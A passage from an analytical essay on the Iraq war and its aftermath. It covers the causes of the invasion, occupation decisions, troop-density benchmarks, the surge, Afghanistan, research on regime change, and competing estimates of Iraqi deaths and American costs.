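Primacy alone was not enough to cause the Iraq war. The United States had it throughout the 1990s and did not invade Iraq. Even primacy and September 11 together did not lead to an invasion of Iran or North Korea.

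Primacy was much more plausibly a permissive condition, meaning that it made the war possible without causing it. Both of Stieb's schools treat the end of the Cold War as essential, since it is hard to imagine the United States invading a mid-sized country with Soviet ties while the Soviet Union could respond. Another contributor to The Duck of Minerva describes the condition as the absence of any great power prepared to deter or punish American military action. Leaders can attempt regime change without this advantage, as they did in the fall of 1950, when American-led forces entered North Korea to unite the peninsula under the southern government and a Chinese army drove them back. In 2003 France, Germany and Russia opposed the invasion of Iraq, but none of them would fight to stop it.

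Calling primacy a "permissive" cause understates its role, because primacy made the war look easy and that expectation was part of the decision to fight. It is less certain that officials also fought to preserve primacy. Hakan Tunc, a member of the security school, objects that removing such a minor rival could not have changed the global balance of power. Butt could reply that the officials he quotes cared about America's reputation rather than the balance of power, but those officials usually linked reputation to preventing terrorism.

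### Whether another president would have gone to war

If primacy and September 11 together made an invasion of Iraq nearly certain, it should not have mattered much who was president. The political scientist Frank Harvey tested this in *Explaining the Iraq War* (2012) by asking what Al Gore would have done if he had won the 2000 election.

Harvey thinks Gore would probably have ended up at war with Iraq too. Gore had been one of the leading hawks on Iraq in the Clinton administration, and his 2000 campaign was more assertive about American leadership than Bush's. His views of Saddam and Iraq's suspected weapons were close to those that Bush's advisers held after September 11, and he would have faced pressure from Republicans in Congress. Harvey also argues that the neoconservatives, a loose movement that favored using American power to spread democracy, lost most of the prewar debates inside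 the administration. He believes Bush's 2002 policy was meant to revive containment through tougher inspections backed by a threat of force. Gore could have taken the same steps, each of them defensible, and by March 2003 he too could have had an army in Kuwait while Saddam had still not fully complied.

Butt rejects parts of Harvey's story but agrees that Gore might well have invaded Iraq. He notes that John Kerry, Hillary Clinton, Joe Biden and John Edwards voted to authorize the war, and claims that the parties did not differ significantly over it. That goes too far, because most House Democrats voted against the authorization. Gore warned in a September 2002 speech that attacking Iraq would damage the campaign against al-Qaeda. Harvey's defenders can fairly reply that a politician out of office is freer to oppose a war than a president whom voters would blame for the next attack.

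Butt's evidence makes it harder for him to agree with Harvey. The memos about showing strength came largely from Rumsfeld, Feith and Paul Wolfowitz, and Gore would not have appointed any of them. If their wish to show strength drove the war, the 2000 election mattered a great deal.

Harvey's case is strong for the steps before the invasion but weaker for the invasion itself. After September 11, almost any president would probably have demanded that inspectors return to Iraq, and might well have sent troops to back up the demand. But by March 2003 the inspectors were asking for more time, and the United States had the power to invade then or to wait. A different president is most likely to have chosen differently at that point.

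## What military dominance could not do in Iraq and Afghanistan, 2003 to 2021

American troops took central Baghdad on April 9, 2003, three weeks after the invasion began. By then the Iraqi army had largely stopped fighting, but American soldiers fought in Iraq until the end of 2011, and some returned in 2014.

### Looting and two orders

Looting began as soon as the government fell. The Americans had too few soldiers in Baghdad to stop it, and most had no orders to try. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2004), looters gutted 17 of Iraq's 23 ministries. American troops protected the Oil Ministry but not the ministries around it, which led some Iraqis to conclude that the invaders had come for the oil. The Hawza, the Shia religious establishment, protected many of Baghdad's hospitals, and its leaders made sure people remembered this.

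Iraq's power grid produced about 4,075 megawatts before the war, but only 711 in mid-April. Looters and saboteurs destroyed nearly 1,000 electrical towers. Power plants needed fuel oil, and refineries needed electricity to make it, so engineers had trouble restarting either.

On March 10 Bush had approved a plan to hand power quickly to an interim Iraqi authority, on the assumption that Iraq's ministries would survive the invasion. Jay Garner, the retired general in charge of reconstruction, gathered more than 200 Iraqi leaders in Baghdad on April 28, and they agreed to create an interim government at a meeting four weeks later. That meeting never produced one, because Bush had changed his mind. On May 6 he appointed L. Paul Bremer, a former diplomat who had never served in the Middle East, and told him to take the time he needed. Bremer arrived on May 12. Four days later he gave his new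 Coalition Provisional Authority all executive, legislative and judicial power in Iraq and set no date for giving it up.

American commanders kept sending troops home under their earlier orders until July 11, two months after the United States had begun preparing for a long occupation.

On May 16 Bremer also signed the Coalition Provisional Authority's *De-Ba'athification of Iraqi Society*, an order against the Baath Party, through which Saddam had ruled. He cited the party's abuses, Iraqis' fear of its surviving networks, and the threat it posed to coalition troops. The order barred the party's top four ranks from public jobs. It also removed every full party member from the top three layers of management in ministries, universities, hospitals and state companies.

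American intelligence agencies estimated that the ban on the Baath Party's top four ranks would affect about 20,000 people, or 1 percent of the party. But most senior officials belonged to the party, so the order removed many of the people who knew how to run the state. Many Shia and Kurds, whom Saddam had persecuted, wanted a thorough purge. Garner and the CIA's station chief in Baghdad urged Bremer to soften the order, but he replied that he had his instructions.

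A week later Bremer signed the Coalition Provisional Authority's *Dissolution of Entities* (2003), which abolished the armed forces, the Defense Ministry and the intelligence services. In a covering memorandum he noted that the ministry alone had about 400,000 employees. He wanted to "maintain the momentum" of the campaign against the Baath Party and expected the order to be popular. But he warned that cutting off all military pensioners would risk "serious discontent, increased terrorism, and much higher crime rates".

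Bremer therefore proposed to continue most pensions and to give dismissed employees one payment worth about a month's salary. Officers ranked colonel or above would get nothing unless they could prove they had not been senior party members. The Authority had no list of employees, so even these payments would come late. It planned a new army, but this would have few places for former soldiers, especially officers.

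Bremer's defenders have a serious argument against restoring the old Iraqi army unchanged. They say that it had already dissolved itself, since its conscripts had gone home and looters had stripped its barracks, and that recalling Saddam's officers might have turned Shia and Kurds against the occupation. But the Authority could have called soldiers back selectively, or at least paid them from the start. It agreed to pay monthly stipends after former soldiers protested in Baghdad that June. General David Petraeus, who later commanded the coalition's forces, told American investigators that people dismissed without a future "will have no interest in helping you reach your goals", as Executive Magazine reports.

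### Where American superiority held and where it shrank

In *Command of the Commons*, published that summer, the political scientist Barry Posen (2003) explained why the United States could easily reach any country and still have trouble once it got there. He argued that it had command of the commons, meaning the sea, space, and the air above about 15,000 feet. Other states could use these areas in peacetime, but the United States got far more military use out of them, could threaten to keep others out, and would win any fight over them.

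Command of the commons depended on equipment few countries could afford, such as nuclear submarines at more than $1 billion each and aircraft carriers at $5 billion. That command let the United States move a large army across the world, cut off an opponent's supplies, and study the opponent from space before attacking. The embargo on Iraq after 1990 had kept Saddam from modernizing his forces, which made the 2003 invasion easier.

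Posen used the term "contested zones" for the areas closer to an opponent's territory, where weaker forces had a good chance of doing real damage. Local forces usually cared more about the result than the Americans did, knew the ground, and had plenty of young men to fight. They had also studied how American forces fought, and the weapons for close combat were cheap.

Posen's main example of a low-altitude threat was antiaircraft guns, which are simple, numerous and hard to suppress. In one raid in 2003, Iraqi gunners damaged 27 of 35 American attack helicopters and brought one down. An Iraqi observer had watched the helicopters take off and phoned a warning, and the Iraqis then switched off the local power grid for a few seconds to alert the other gunners. Pilots could avoid the guns by staying above 15,000 feet. Radar-guided missiles could still reach them there, but American forces could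 usually suppress the missiles for a while by jamming their radars or by attacking, which made the crews switch the radars off, though the launchers often survived. From that height, however, pilots had more trouble finding troops and telling real tanks from decoys. This was one reason NATO's bombing did little damage to Serbian field forces in Kosovo.

Near hostile coasts, the cheap weapons were mines, small boats and missiles fired from trucks. In the late 1980s an Iranian mine costing about $1,500 nearly sank an American frigate. In 2003 British, American and Australian mine hunters took nearly a week to clear the channel to the Iraqi port of Umm Qasr. They found eleven mines, and the Iraqis had been preparing to lay another 76. Posen thought Iran could master this kind of warfare within a decade. The United States attacked Iran in 2026, mainly from the air.

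Cities worried him more. By a military rule of thumb, a company needs a whole day to capture a single well-defended block and loses 30 to 40 percent of its soldiers doing it. After two such fights it would need months to recover. The active Army had about 180 infantry companies, so by this rule it could take about 360 blocks before it had to rebuild them. Saddam did not prepare a serious defense of Baghdad, but the fighting in smaller towns gave some idea of the danger. The Marines provided about a third of the American ground forces in the invasion but suffered more than half of the casualties, which their commander attributed to close fighting in towns along their route.

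The best test of the rule came in November 2004, when American troops captured Fallujah, a city west of Baghdad that insurgents had fortified, with far fewer losses than the rule predicted. Most residents had already left, and the attackers used tanks, artillery and bombs that wrecked much of the city. Posen had expected the United States to keep winning battles in the contested zones. He underestimated American skill in cities, but he was right that superiority there would require more lives and resources and achieve less than it did at sea or in the air.

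Winning battles did not end the war in Iraq, because insurgents rarely needed to hold ground. They could bury a bomb beside a road, set it off from a distance and go home. They had plenty of explosives, since the invading force had been too small to guard Iraq's ammunition depots. American pilots could destroy almost any building they could identify, but they could not tell the men who had planted a bomb from their neighbors. To find the bombers, the Americans needed soldiers or police who knew the neighborhood and residents willing to talk to them.

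### Seven soldiers per thousand people

The best-known benchmark for the size of an occupying force comes from Quinlivan (1995), in *Force Requirements in Stability Operations*. He argued that the number of troops needed to keep order depends on the size of the population they must protect, not on the number of guerrillas. He counted soldiers and police together, including local ones. In hard cases such as Malaya and Northern Ireland, governments had used about 20 for every 1,000 inhabitants. For Iraq's 25 million people, this gives the same total as NATO's starting ratio in Bosnia and Kosovo:

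20 × 25,000,000 / 1,000 = 500,000.

A force of 170,000, about the American peak in 2007, gives

170,000 / 25,000 = 6.8, or roughly 7 per 1,000.

The table sets the Iraq figures beside Quinlivan's cases. The rows for Iraq count only foreign troops.

| Case | Security personnel per 1,000 people | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| United States, ordinary policing | 2.3 | A generally peaceful population |
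| American zone of Germany, from late 1945 | 2.2 | Public order in a defeated country |
| United Nations in Cambodia, early 1990s | 2.2 | A ceasefire and an election, without the means to coerce the factions |
| Punjab, India, 1990s | 5.7 | A harsh campaign against Sikh militants |
| Dominican Republic, 1965 | 6.6 | Separating the sides in an early civil war |
| Malaya, 1952 | 20 | A British campaign against communist guerrillas |
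| Northern Ireland | 20 | More than 25 years of violence |
| Iraq, mid-2003 | 6.4 | Nearly 160,000 foreign troops |
| Iraq, November 2007 | 6.8 | 170,300 American troops |

The United States could not have filled the gap alone for long. Soldiers have to come home to rest and retrain. If an army keeps a fraction *f* of its troops abroad on tours of *T* months, each soldier has

*T* × (1/*f* − 1)

months at home between tours. With a third of the force abroad on six-month tours, that is a year. Keeping 500,000 Americans in Iraq at this pace would have required 1.5 million troops, more than the entire active-duty military of 1.37 million in 2000.

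In numbers alone, Iraqis could have filled the shortfall of about 330,000 people, since the Defense Ministry that Bremer dissolved had employed some 400,000. Many would not have returned, and many Iraqis would not have trusted those who did. Even so, if the benchmark is right, the order dissolving the army made it impossible to meet for years.

Little evidence supports the benchmark. Quinlivan called his cases "suggestive rather than definitive", and some of them did not succeed. He argued that enough troops are necessary but not sufficient. Northern Ireland had 20 per 1,000 for a quarter of a century, and the violence ended only after a political settlement. The Americans kept order in Germany with about a tenth of that ratio. It is also impossible to separate cause from effect with only a few cases, because governments send more troops to the worst conflicts.

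Studies of the link between troop density and success have reached different conclusions, partly because some counted only the population of the areas where fighting took place and some counted avoiding military defeat as success. A study published by the U.S. Army found that the number of troops needed rises with the intensity of the insurgency and falls as local troops make up a larger share of the force, so no single ratio can suit every country.

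According to Small Wars Journal, the Army endorsed Quinlivan's approach in its 2006 counterinsurgency manual. The armed services left the figure out of their joint manual in 2009, and by 2014 neither manual contained any such benchmark. It is still reasonable to conclude that the force in Iraq was too small in 2003, whether the right number was 300,000 or 500,000, because it failed to guard ministries, borders and ammunition depots.

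### Civil war and the surge

Sunni Arabs, roughly a fifth of the population, had dominated Iraq's government and officer corps. The orders against the Baath Party and the army fell heavily on them, and many concluded that the new Iraq had no place for them. Former officers, nationalists and Islamists began attacking the occupiers and the Iraqis who worked with them. The most violent group became al-Qaeda in Iraq, whose Jordanian founder, Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, also attacked Shia civilians to start a civil war. Most Sunnis stayed away from the election of January 2005, which left Shia and Kurdish parties in control of writing the constitution.

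In February 2006 bombers destroyed the dome of a major Shia shrine in Samarra. Shia militias, some of them working inside the police, killed Sunnis in revenge, and Sunni groups bombed Shia markets and mosques. McCallion attributes the spread of the killing to what Posen calls the ethnic security dilemma. When the state can't protect people, each community arms itself. Its neighbors can't tell whether the new militia is for defense or attack, so they arm too, and may strike first. Even people who never wanted a war then have good reason to join their own side's militia. American troops could defeat any of these militias in battle, but a family would still need a militia's protection if the troops left the neighborhood at night.

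In January 2007 Bush ordered the troop increase that became known as the surge. According to Downsizing Government's *Rightsizing U.S. Ground Forces*, the American force grew from 131,500 that month to 170,300 in November. Petraeus moved many troops from large bases to small posts in Baghdad's neighborhoods. The Army extended tours from 12 months to 15 to keep enough soldiers there. Violence rose at first, then fell steeply in the second half of the year and stayed far below its earlier level.

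The additional troops probably did not achieve this by numbers alone. They raised the American presence from 5.3 to 6.8 per 1,000 Iraqis, still about a third of the benchmark. Other things had also changed. In Anbar, the mainly Sunni province west of Baghdad, tribal leaders had turned against al-Qaeda in 2006, before the surge. In August 2007 the Shia cleric Moqtada al-Sadr ordered his militia to stop fighting. Killings and expulsions had emptied many mixed neighborhoods, so militias had fewer places where they could reach people of the other sect.

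But the surge probably mattered too. Some Sunni tribes had tried to break with al-Qaeda earlier, and al-Qaeda had killed many of their leaders. In 2007 American troops were nearby to protect the tribes, and the United States paid roughly 100,000 local men, mostly Sunnis, to guard their own areas. That added about 4 guards per 1,000 Iraqis, more than twice the number of troops the surge added. The most plausible explanation is that the tribes and the American troops needed each other. If so, the surge is good evidence for working with local forces and weaker evidence for sending more Americans.

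### Withdrawal and Islamic State

Bush intended the surge to give Iraqi politicians time to settle how Sunnis, Shia and Kurds would share power, but they made little lasting progress. Prime Minister Nouri al-Maliki, a Shia, distrusted the Sunni guards, and his government gave permanent jobs to only a minority of them.

In 2008 Bush and Maliki signed an agreement that required all American troops to leave by the end of 2011. Barack Obama's administration later discussed keeping several thousand troops in Iraq, but Iraq's leaders would not ask parliament to protect those troops from prosecution in Iraqi courts, and Obama did not press hard for a large force. The last convoy left on December 18, 2011. The next day the Iraqi authorities issued an arrest warrant for Tariq al-Hashimi, the Sunni vice president.

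Al-Qaeda in Iraq recovered during the civil war that began in neighboring Syria in 2011. Under the name Islamic State, it recruited Sunnis whom Maliki's government had alienated, and former officers of Saddam's army held senior posts. In June 2014 it captured Mosul, one of Iraq's largest cities, from a much larger Iraqi force that the United States had trained and equipped. Many of the soldiers fled, and some of those on the payroll did not exist.

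The United States returned to Iraq with aircraft, advisers and a few thousand troops, and Iraqi and Kurdish forces did most of the ground fighting. They retook Mosul in July 2017 after nine months of fighting. As in Afghanistan in 2001, American air power was very effective when local troops were willing to take and hold ground.

Critics of the withdrawal argue that American troops would have noticed the Iraqi army's decay and restrained Maliki. The troops probably would have helped with the army, but it is less certain that they would have restrained Maliki, because he was already excluding Sunni rivals while tens of thousands of Americans were in the country. Opponents of the war reply that without the invasion there would have been no al-Qaeda in Iraq to revive.

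### Afghanistan

The Taliban lost power within weeks in 2001, but their leaders escaped, many of them to Pakistan. In March 2002 American forces attacked al-Qaeda fighters in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan. Posen estimates that, despite satellites and drones, the Americans had found no more than half of the fighters' prepared positions. Gunfire put four of the seven American attack helicopters out of action. The fighters had rifles, machine guns, mortars and rocket-propelled grenades of Soviet design. Many of them escaped in bad weather.

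Washington then shifted its attention to Iraq. The United States had an average of fewer than 25,000 troops in Afghanistan in 2007, less than one for every 1,000 Afghans, while the Taliban were recovering. The surge in Iraq seemed to succeed, which encouraged demands for a similar one in Afghanistan, and Obama raised the force there to about 100,000 by 2010. The reinforcements drove the Taliban out of some districts, but the Taliban could still retreat to Pakistan, and many Afghans saw their own officials as corrupt. No tribal revolt against the Taliban matched the scale of the one in Anbar against al-Qaeda.

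In February 2020 Donald Trump's administration agreed with the Taliban that foreign troops would leave Afghanistan. The Afghan government was not part of the agreement. Joe Biden confirmed the withdrawal in April 2021. The Taliban entered Kabul on August 15, before the last American troops had left.

The US special inspector general for Afghan reconstruction concluded that the decision to withdraw was the most important factor in the Afghan army's collapse. The United States had built an army that relied on American air strikes and on contractors to maintain its aircraft. When it withdrew both, Afghan soldiers lost confidence that anyone would support them, and many gave up without a fight. The inspector general also blamed corruption, a centralized government that many Afghans did not consider legitimate, and President Ashraf Ghani, who governed through a small circle and kept replacing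 commanders.

These findings partly support both sides of the argument over leaving Afghanistan. A small American force might have kept the government in power for longer. But after almost twenty years, the government still could not survive without foreign support, and nobody had shown how many more years it would need before it could.

### What usually follows regime change

Iraq and Afghanistan might have been unusually difficult. The political scientists Alexander Downes and Jonathan Monten checked this in *Forced to Be Free*, a statistical study of seventy cases in the twentieth century in which one state overthrew another's government.

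*Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy* (Downes and Monten, 2013) compares countries where outsiders changed the government with similar countries where they did not. Simply counting how many of the first group became democratic would have been misleading, because governments that outsiders can easily overthrow tend to rule poor, weak countries, which seldom become democracies anyway. Downes and Monten found that the countries that experienced regime change made little democratic progress on average and were no more likely than the others to become stable democracies. Democratic interveners did no better than authoritarian ones, and the United States did no better than other democracies.

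Replacing only the leader worked worst. The coups that the United States backed in Iran in 1953 and Chile in 1973 brought in rulers who set up dictatorships. Building new institutions, for example by sponsoring elections, sometimes worked, but only where conditions already favored democracy: a developed economy, few ethnic or social divisions, and earlier experience of representative government. Outsiders also did well when they restored a democracy that an invader had recently removed, as the Allies did in France, Belgium and the Netherlands, but those cases are little evidence that outsiders can create a democracy from nothing.

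Downes and Monten conclude that the countries whose governments are easiest to overthrow are the least likely to become democratic afterwards. Afghanistan was among the world's poorest countries, and Iraq was deeply divided. A decade after the invasion, Freedom House, an American organization that scores countries' political freedom, rated Iraq barely better than it had under Saddam.

The research covers few successes, which makes it hard to separate the effect of local conditions from the effect of the occupiers' effort. Many of the successes date from 1945, when favorable local conditions coincided with total defeat, large occupying armies and generous aid.

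Democracy was not the only aim of regime change, so Downes also studied violence. He found that more than 40 percent of countries that had regime change imposed on them had a civil war within ten years, according to Bunk's *Regime Change Doesn't Work*. One reason is that the new rulers may fight to destroy what remains of the old regime, as in Hungary in 1919, when they killed roughly 5,000 supposed communists and supporters. Many of the target countries were already unstable, so the 40 percent figure alone can't show that regime change caused the wars. But Downes (2023) also concludes in *Catastrophic Success*, from two centuries of cases, that regime change makes civil war and the violent removal of leaders more likely, and doesn't reduce the chance of conflict between the intervening state and its target.

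Foreign-imposed regime change does not reliably produce a friendly government. *You Can't Always Get What You Want* (Downes and O'Rourke, 2016) found that it damaged relations between the two countries more often than it improved them. A new leader who owes power to foreigners still has to satisfy people at home, whose interests may conflict with the foreigners'. Iraq fits this pattern only partly. Its new government was much closer to Iran than Saddam had been, but it also cooperated with Washington against Islamic State.

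### Whether better planning or a longer stay could have worked

According to *A Formula for Iraq* in The Wilson Quarterly, James Dobbins, who had worked on the RAND study of nation-building, argued in 2003 that outsiders could build democratic states if they committed enough troops and money. On this view, the United States failed in Iraq because it committed too few troops and too little money.

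The mistakes of 2003 support Dobbins's view. More troops could have guarded the ministries and ammunition depots, and the Authority could have removed fewer Baath Party members and kept paying Iraqi soldiers. American officials proposed some of these measures at the time, so recognizing their value did not require hindsight. The measures would very likely have made the insurgency smaller, but they would not have settled who was to rule Iraq, since any fair election would have transferred power from Sunnis to Shia, and Iran would still have backed its allies there.

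Germany and Japan are the best evidence that a long and generous occupation can change a country. The United States committed millions of troops to occupying them, paid for much of their recovery, and brought them into the new international economic institutions. But as McCallion points out, the United States produced about half of the world's output at the time, and the Soviet threat gave Americans, Germans, and Japanese a strong reason to cooperate. Germany and Japan also had industrial economies and some experience of democratic government. Iraq and Afghanistan had much less industry and democratic experience, and many of their people saw the Americans as the main threat.

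The occupation of Germany after World War II also gives little support to the idea that success depends on troop numbers. The occupation force quickly shrank to a police force of about 2 per 1,000 inhabitants because few Germans resisted. The United States could not have reproduced that lack of resistance in Iraq just by sending more troops.

The surge is better evidence for a longer stay, since it reduced the killing and the improvement lasted several years. Keeping troops in Iraq after 2011 might have preserved it. But to stay, the United States had to either win the consent of Iraq's elected leaders, who would not accept the legal terms it wanted, or overrule the government it had helped create.

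## What the Iraq war cost, and what should be counted

The Pentagon published the names of the nearly 4,500 American service members who died in Iraq. No government kept such a list of the Iraqi dead, so researchers have had to estimate how many died, and one well-known estimate is almost nine times another for the same period. Estimates of the war's financial cost also differ widely, mainly because some count only what the government has already spent, while others add interest and decades of care for the wounded.

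### How many Iraqis died

*The public record of violent deaths following the 2003 invasion of Iraq* is the largest public record of the killings. It comes from Iraq Body Count, a project that British and American volunteers founded in January 2003. They gather reports from news organizations, morgues, hospitals and aid groups, and count only the civilian killings they can document. Their total is between 187,499 and 211,046 civilians, or about 300,000 people with combatants included.

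The project misses killings that nobody reported. In 2011 the public health researcher Amy Hagopian asked a *New York Times* reporter why the paper had not covered the assassination of a medical school dean in Baghdad. He said there were many assassinations every day and the paper could not cover them all.

Surveys can find such deaths. Interviewers visit randomly chosen clusters of neighboring households and ask who has died, and researchers scale the answers up to the whole population. In a small survey each reported death stands for thousands, so a few unrepresentative clusters can distort the national figure.

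In 2006, *The Lancet* published a survey by a team led by Gilbert Burnham of Johns Hopkins University, covering 1,849 households in 47 clusters. Spagat (2024), in *The violent death toll from the Iraq War*, calculates from the team's data that about 670,000 Iraqis had died violently by mid-2006. One cluster included 24 deaths from July 2006, after the survey period had ended, which add about 50,000 to the total. Critics argue that the interviewers began from main streets, where violence was probably more common than elsewhere.

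The American Association for Public Opinion Research censured Burnham in 2009 for refusing to disclose basic facts about the survey's methods. Johns Hopkins suspended him because he had collected details that identified the people interviewed, after promising not to. The university did not investigate separate evidence that some of the data were fabricated.

The Iraq Family Health Survey covered almost the same period with five times as many households and estimated 151,000 violent deaths, after two large upward adjustments. Interviewers could not safely visit 115 of the 1,086 clusters, so the researchers filled the gap using ratios from Iraq Body Count. They then multiplied the result by more than 1.6 to allow for deaths that families had not reported. Without these adjustments, the estimate would be about 73,000. Spagat thinks the adjustments were too large, though he accepts that there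 was good reason to allow for the missing clusters.

The table gives violent deaths from March 2003 to mid-2006, as Spagat calculates or reports them. All the figures include combatants.

| Source | Evidence | Violent deaths | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq Body Count, with combatants added | Documented killings | 77,000 | None, since it is a count |
| 2006 *Lancet* survey | 1,849 households | 670,000 | 440,000 to 930,000 |
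| Iraq Family Health Survey | 9,345 households | 151,000 | 104,000 to 223,000 |
| 2013 *PLOS Medicine* survey | 1,960 households | 110,000 | 67,000 to 160,000 |

Spagat isn't a neutral judge, since he has written about Iraq Body Count with its founders. But the case against the *Lancet* figure doesn't depend on him, because two other teams surveyed different samples of Iraqi households and found far fewer deaths. Burnham himself co-authored one of those studies, the 2013 survey.

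That survey, which Hagopian, Flaxman and colleagues (2013), in *Mortality in Iraq Associated with the 2003–2011 War and Occupation*, describe in detail, is best known for a different kind of figure. They estimated excess deaths, meaning all deaths beyond those expected without the war. These include people who died because hospitals, clean water or medicine were no longer available. The researchers found 4.55 deaths a year per 1,000 people during the war and 2.89 in the 26 months before it. Iraq had roughly 29 million people over the eight and a third years they studied, so the calculation is approximately

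(4.55 − 2.89) / 1,000 × 29,000,000 × 8.33 ≈ 400,000.

The published estimate is 405,000 excess deaths, with a 95 percent range from 48,000 to 751,000. The range is wide partly because the households reported only 383 deaths, few of them from before the war. The prewar death rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.56 to 4.04. Using the higher rate in the formula gives about 120,000 excess deaths, and using the lower one gives about 720,000.

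The researchers also added about 56,000 deaths for families who had left Iraq and could not be interviewed, which raised the total to 461,000. This adjustment is rough. They divided 2 million emigrants into households of 5.34 people and assumed a death in 14.9 percent of those households. Some of the people counted as dead would have died without a war.

A fair estimate is that about 300,000 people died violently over twenty years, and an unknown but probably large number died from the war's indirect effects. Spagat puts the total of violent deaths at roughly 200,000, which is hard to reconcile with Iraq Body Count's current records of about that many civilian deaths alone. He also accepts that the true number could conceivably be twice as high as his.

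Iraqis did much of the killing. In the 2013 survey, respondents blamed coalition forces for 35 percent of violent deaths in their own households and militias for 32 percent. For violent deaths among their brothers and sisters, they blamed militias for 44 percent and the coalition for 27 percent. The militias are responsible for the people they murdered, but those deaths should still be counted as consequences of the invasion if the civil war would not have happened without it.

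### What the United States paid

The table compares prewar forecasts by two Bush officials, Mitch Daniels and Lawrence Lindsey, with the main later estimates, which differ in what they cover.

| Estimate | What it covers | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Daniels, December 2002 | Iraq | $50 billion to $60 billion |
| Lindsey, September 2002 | Iraq | $100 billion to $200 billion |
| Joseph Stiglitz and Linda Bilmes, 2006 | Iraq, including wider costs to the economy | More than $2 trillion |
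| Congressional Budget Office, 2007 | Iraq, Afghanistan and related operations to 2017, with interest | Up to $2.4 trillion |
| Bilmes, 2013 | Iraq and Afghanistan | $4 trillion to $6 trillion |
| Costs of War project, 2023 | Iraq and Syria, with veterans' care to 2050 | $2.89 trillion |

The nonpartisan Congressional Budget Office projected that operations in Iraq, Afghanistan and elsewhere would cost between $1.2 trillion and $1.7 trillion from 2001 to 2017, depending on how fast the troops came home. It offered these figures as illustrations, not predictions. Interest would add $705 billion, according to Dilanian's *Iraq and Afghanistan wars may total $2.4 trillion* (2007). *Rising Cost of War Adds to Depth of Tragedy in Iraq* (2007), a post from Democratic leader Nancy Pelosi's office, put Iraq's share of the total at nearly $2 trillion.

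The budget office does not usually count interest on war debt, and did so only because the House Budget Committee asked. There is a good case for leaving interest out, because adding it to the principal makes a war look more expensive than the same war paid for with taxes. If a government borrows $100 at 4 percent, pays the interest each year and repays the principal after ten years, it pays $140 in all. Discounted at the same 4 percent, those payments are worth $100 today, the amount it borrowed. But later taxpayers must still pay the interest, and borrowing let the government fight without asking voters to pay at the time.

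Care for veterans, by contrast, is a new cost rather than a later payment for an old one. A soldier who loses a leg at 22 may need treatment and disability payments for sixty years. The budget office included such care only up to 2017, according to Government Executive's *Budget office reports war costs could reach $2.4 trillion by 2017* (2007).

Stiglitz, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Bilmes, a public finance specialist at Harvard, had tried to count the long-term costs from the start. According to Fortune (2026), their 2006 total for Iraq was four times the $500 billion in direct costs that the budget office had counted. The two figures measure different things, because theirs also included economic losses that never passed through the federal budget. Bilmes's 2013 range covers both wars, but she later told Harvard Kennedy School (2026) that Iraq had cost $5 trillion, which would leave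 little of that range for Afghanistan.

*Blood and Treasure* (Crawford 2023), from Brown University's Costs of War project, gives the best recent figure for Iraq, putting the cost of the wars in Iraq and Syria at $2.89 trillion. About $1.79 trillion of this had accrued by 2023, and the other $1.1 trillion is for veterans' care through 2050. The $1.79 trillion alone is about 30 times the top of Daniels's range and 9 times the top of Lindsey's. Inflation and the campaign in Syria explain some of the difference, but far from all of it.

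### Losses outside the budget

Iran gained the most from Saddam's fall, which left it without a hostile power of comparable strength on its western border. It had sheltered some of the Shia parties that later won Iraq's elections, and it armed militias that attacked American troops. Its influence had limits. Iraqi governments also worked with Washington, and in 2019 protesters burned down the Iranian consulate in Najaf, one of the holiest Shia cities. Iran would probably have made some of these gains from any change that gave Iraq's Shia majority power, but the United States made that change at its own expense.

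United Nations agencies estimated that 1.7 million Iraqis had left the country by the time of the 2013 study, and other estimates reached 2.4 million. Another 1.3 million had fled to other parts of Iraq. In a 2010 survey, one household in six had moved within the previous five years, most often to escape violence. Islamic State's advance in 2014 uprooted millions more.

The false claims about Iraqi weapons also made it harder for Washington to persuade its allies when it was right. In late 2021 and early 2022, American and British officials warned that Russia was about to invade Ukraine, but the French and German governments doubted them. The Liberal Patriot's *What the Iraq War Wrought* attributes this doubt largely to Iraq. It is hard to know how much of it came from Iraq and how much from the two governments' own reading of Russia. But the false claims gave them a respectable reason to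 discount accurate intelligence almost twenty years later.

A contributor to Just Security's *Remembering the Iraq War* argues that supporters of the invasion did not consider how it would harm other American interests, such as destroying al-Qaeda. The distribution of troops supports this, since in late 2007 the United States had nearly seven soldiers in Iraq for every one in Afghanistan. More troops might not have saved the Afghan government, but without the Iraq war they would have been available when the Taliban were weaker.

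The claim that Iraq distracted Washington from China is harder to test. The war took up senior officials' time and led the Army to train and equip itself to fight insurgents. Barack Obama announced a shift of attention toward Asia in 2011, as the last troops were leaving Iraq. But China's power grew mainly because its economy grew, and it is hard to name an American policy that would have stopped that growth.

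The war also made Americans less willing to use force. In 2013 Obama asked Congress to approve air strikes on Syria after its government used chemical weapons, and he shelved the request when it became clear he might lose. Bunk's *Iraq and the Pathologies of Primacy*, an extract from an essay by Stephen Wertheim, reports that Obama's critics thought Iraq had made him and the public too reluctant to fight. Whether to count this reluctance as a harm or a benefit depends on whether one thinks intervening in Syria would have stopped the killing or led to another Iraq.

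### What defenders count

Defenders of the war point first to Saddam's record. His wars killed Iraqis on a scale comparable to the violence after 2003. *A Novel Method for Verifying War Mortality while Estimating Iraqi Deaths* uses the 2013 survey's interviews, in which people reported on their brothers and sisters, to estimate that 498,761 Iraqis aged 15 to 60 died between 1980 and 1993, 48 percent of them from war injuries. That is about 240,000 war deaths, or 17,000 a year. The same method gives 132,000 violent deaths of adults from 2003 to mid-2011, or 16,000 a year, when Iraq had far more people. Saddam's government also murdered tens of thousands of Kurdish civilians in 1988 and crushed the revolts of 1991.

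Iraqis gained freedoms as well. Since 2005 they have voted in competitive elections, and several prime ministers have left office peacefully. Kurds have kept their own regional government without fearing Saddam's army.

Defenders of the war also count the weapons of mass destruction Saddam Hussein might have built later. The American investigators who found no stockpiles also concluded that he wanted to restore his ability to make such weapons once international sanctions ended. Those sanctions had been weakening before 2003. The invasion ended the danger that he would succeed.

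Some also credit the war with disarming Libya, which Charles Krauthammer had named in 1990 as a possible future Weapon State. Libya gave up its nuclear and chemical programs in December 2003, days after American soldiers captured Saddam. It had wanted relief from sanctions since the 1990s, but its envoys opened the decisive talks just before the invasion, so fear may have helped. Any wider effect on other governments didn't last, because in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow the Libyan leader, Muammar Gaddafi, which gave those governments a reason not to follow his example.

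### Compared with what

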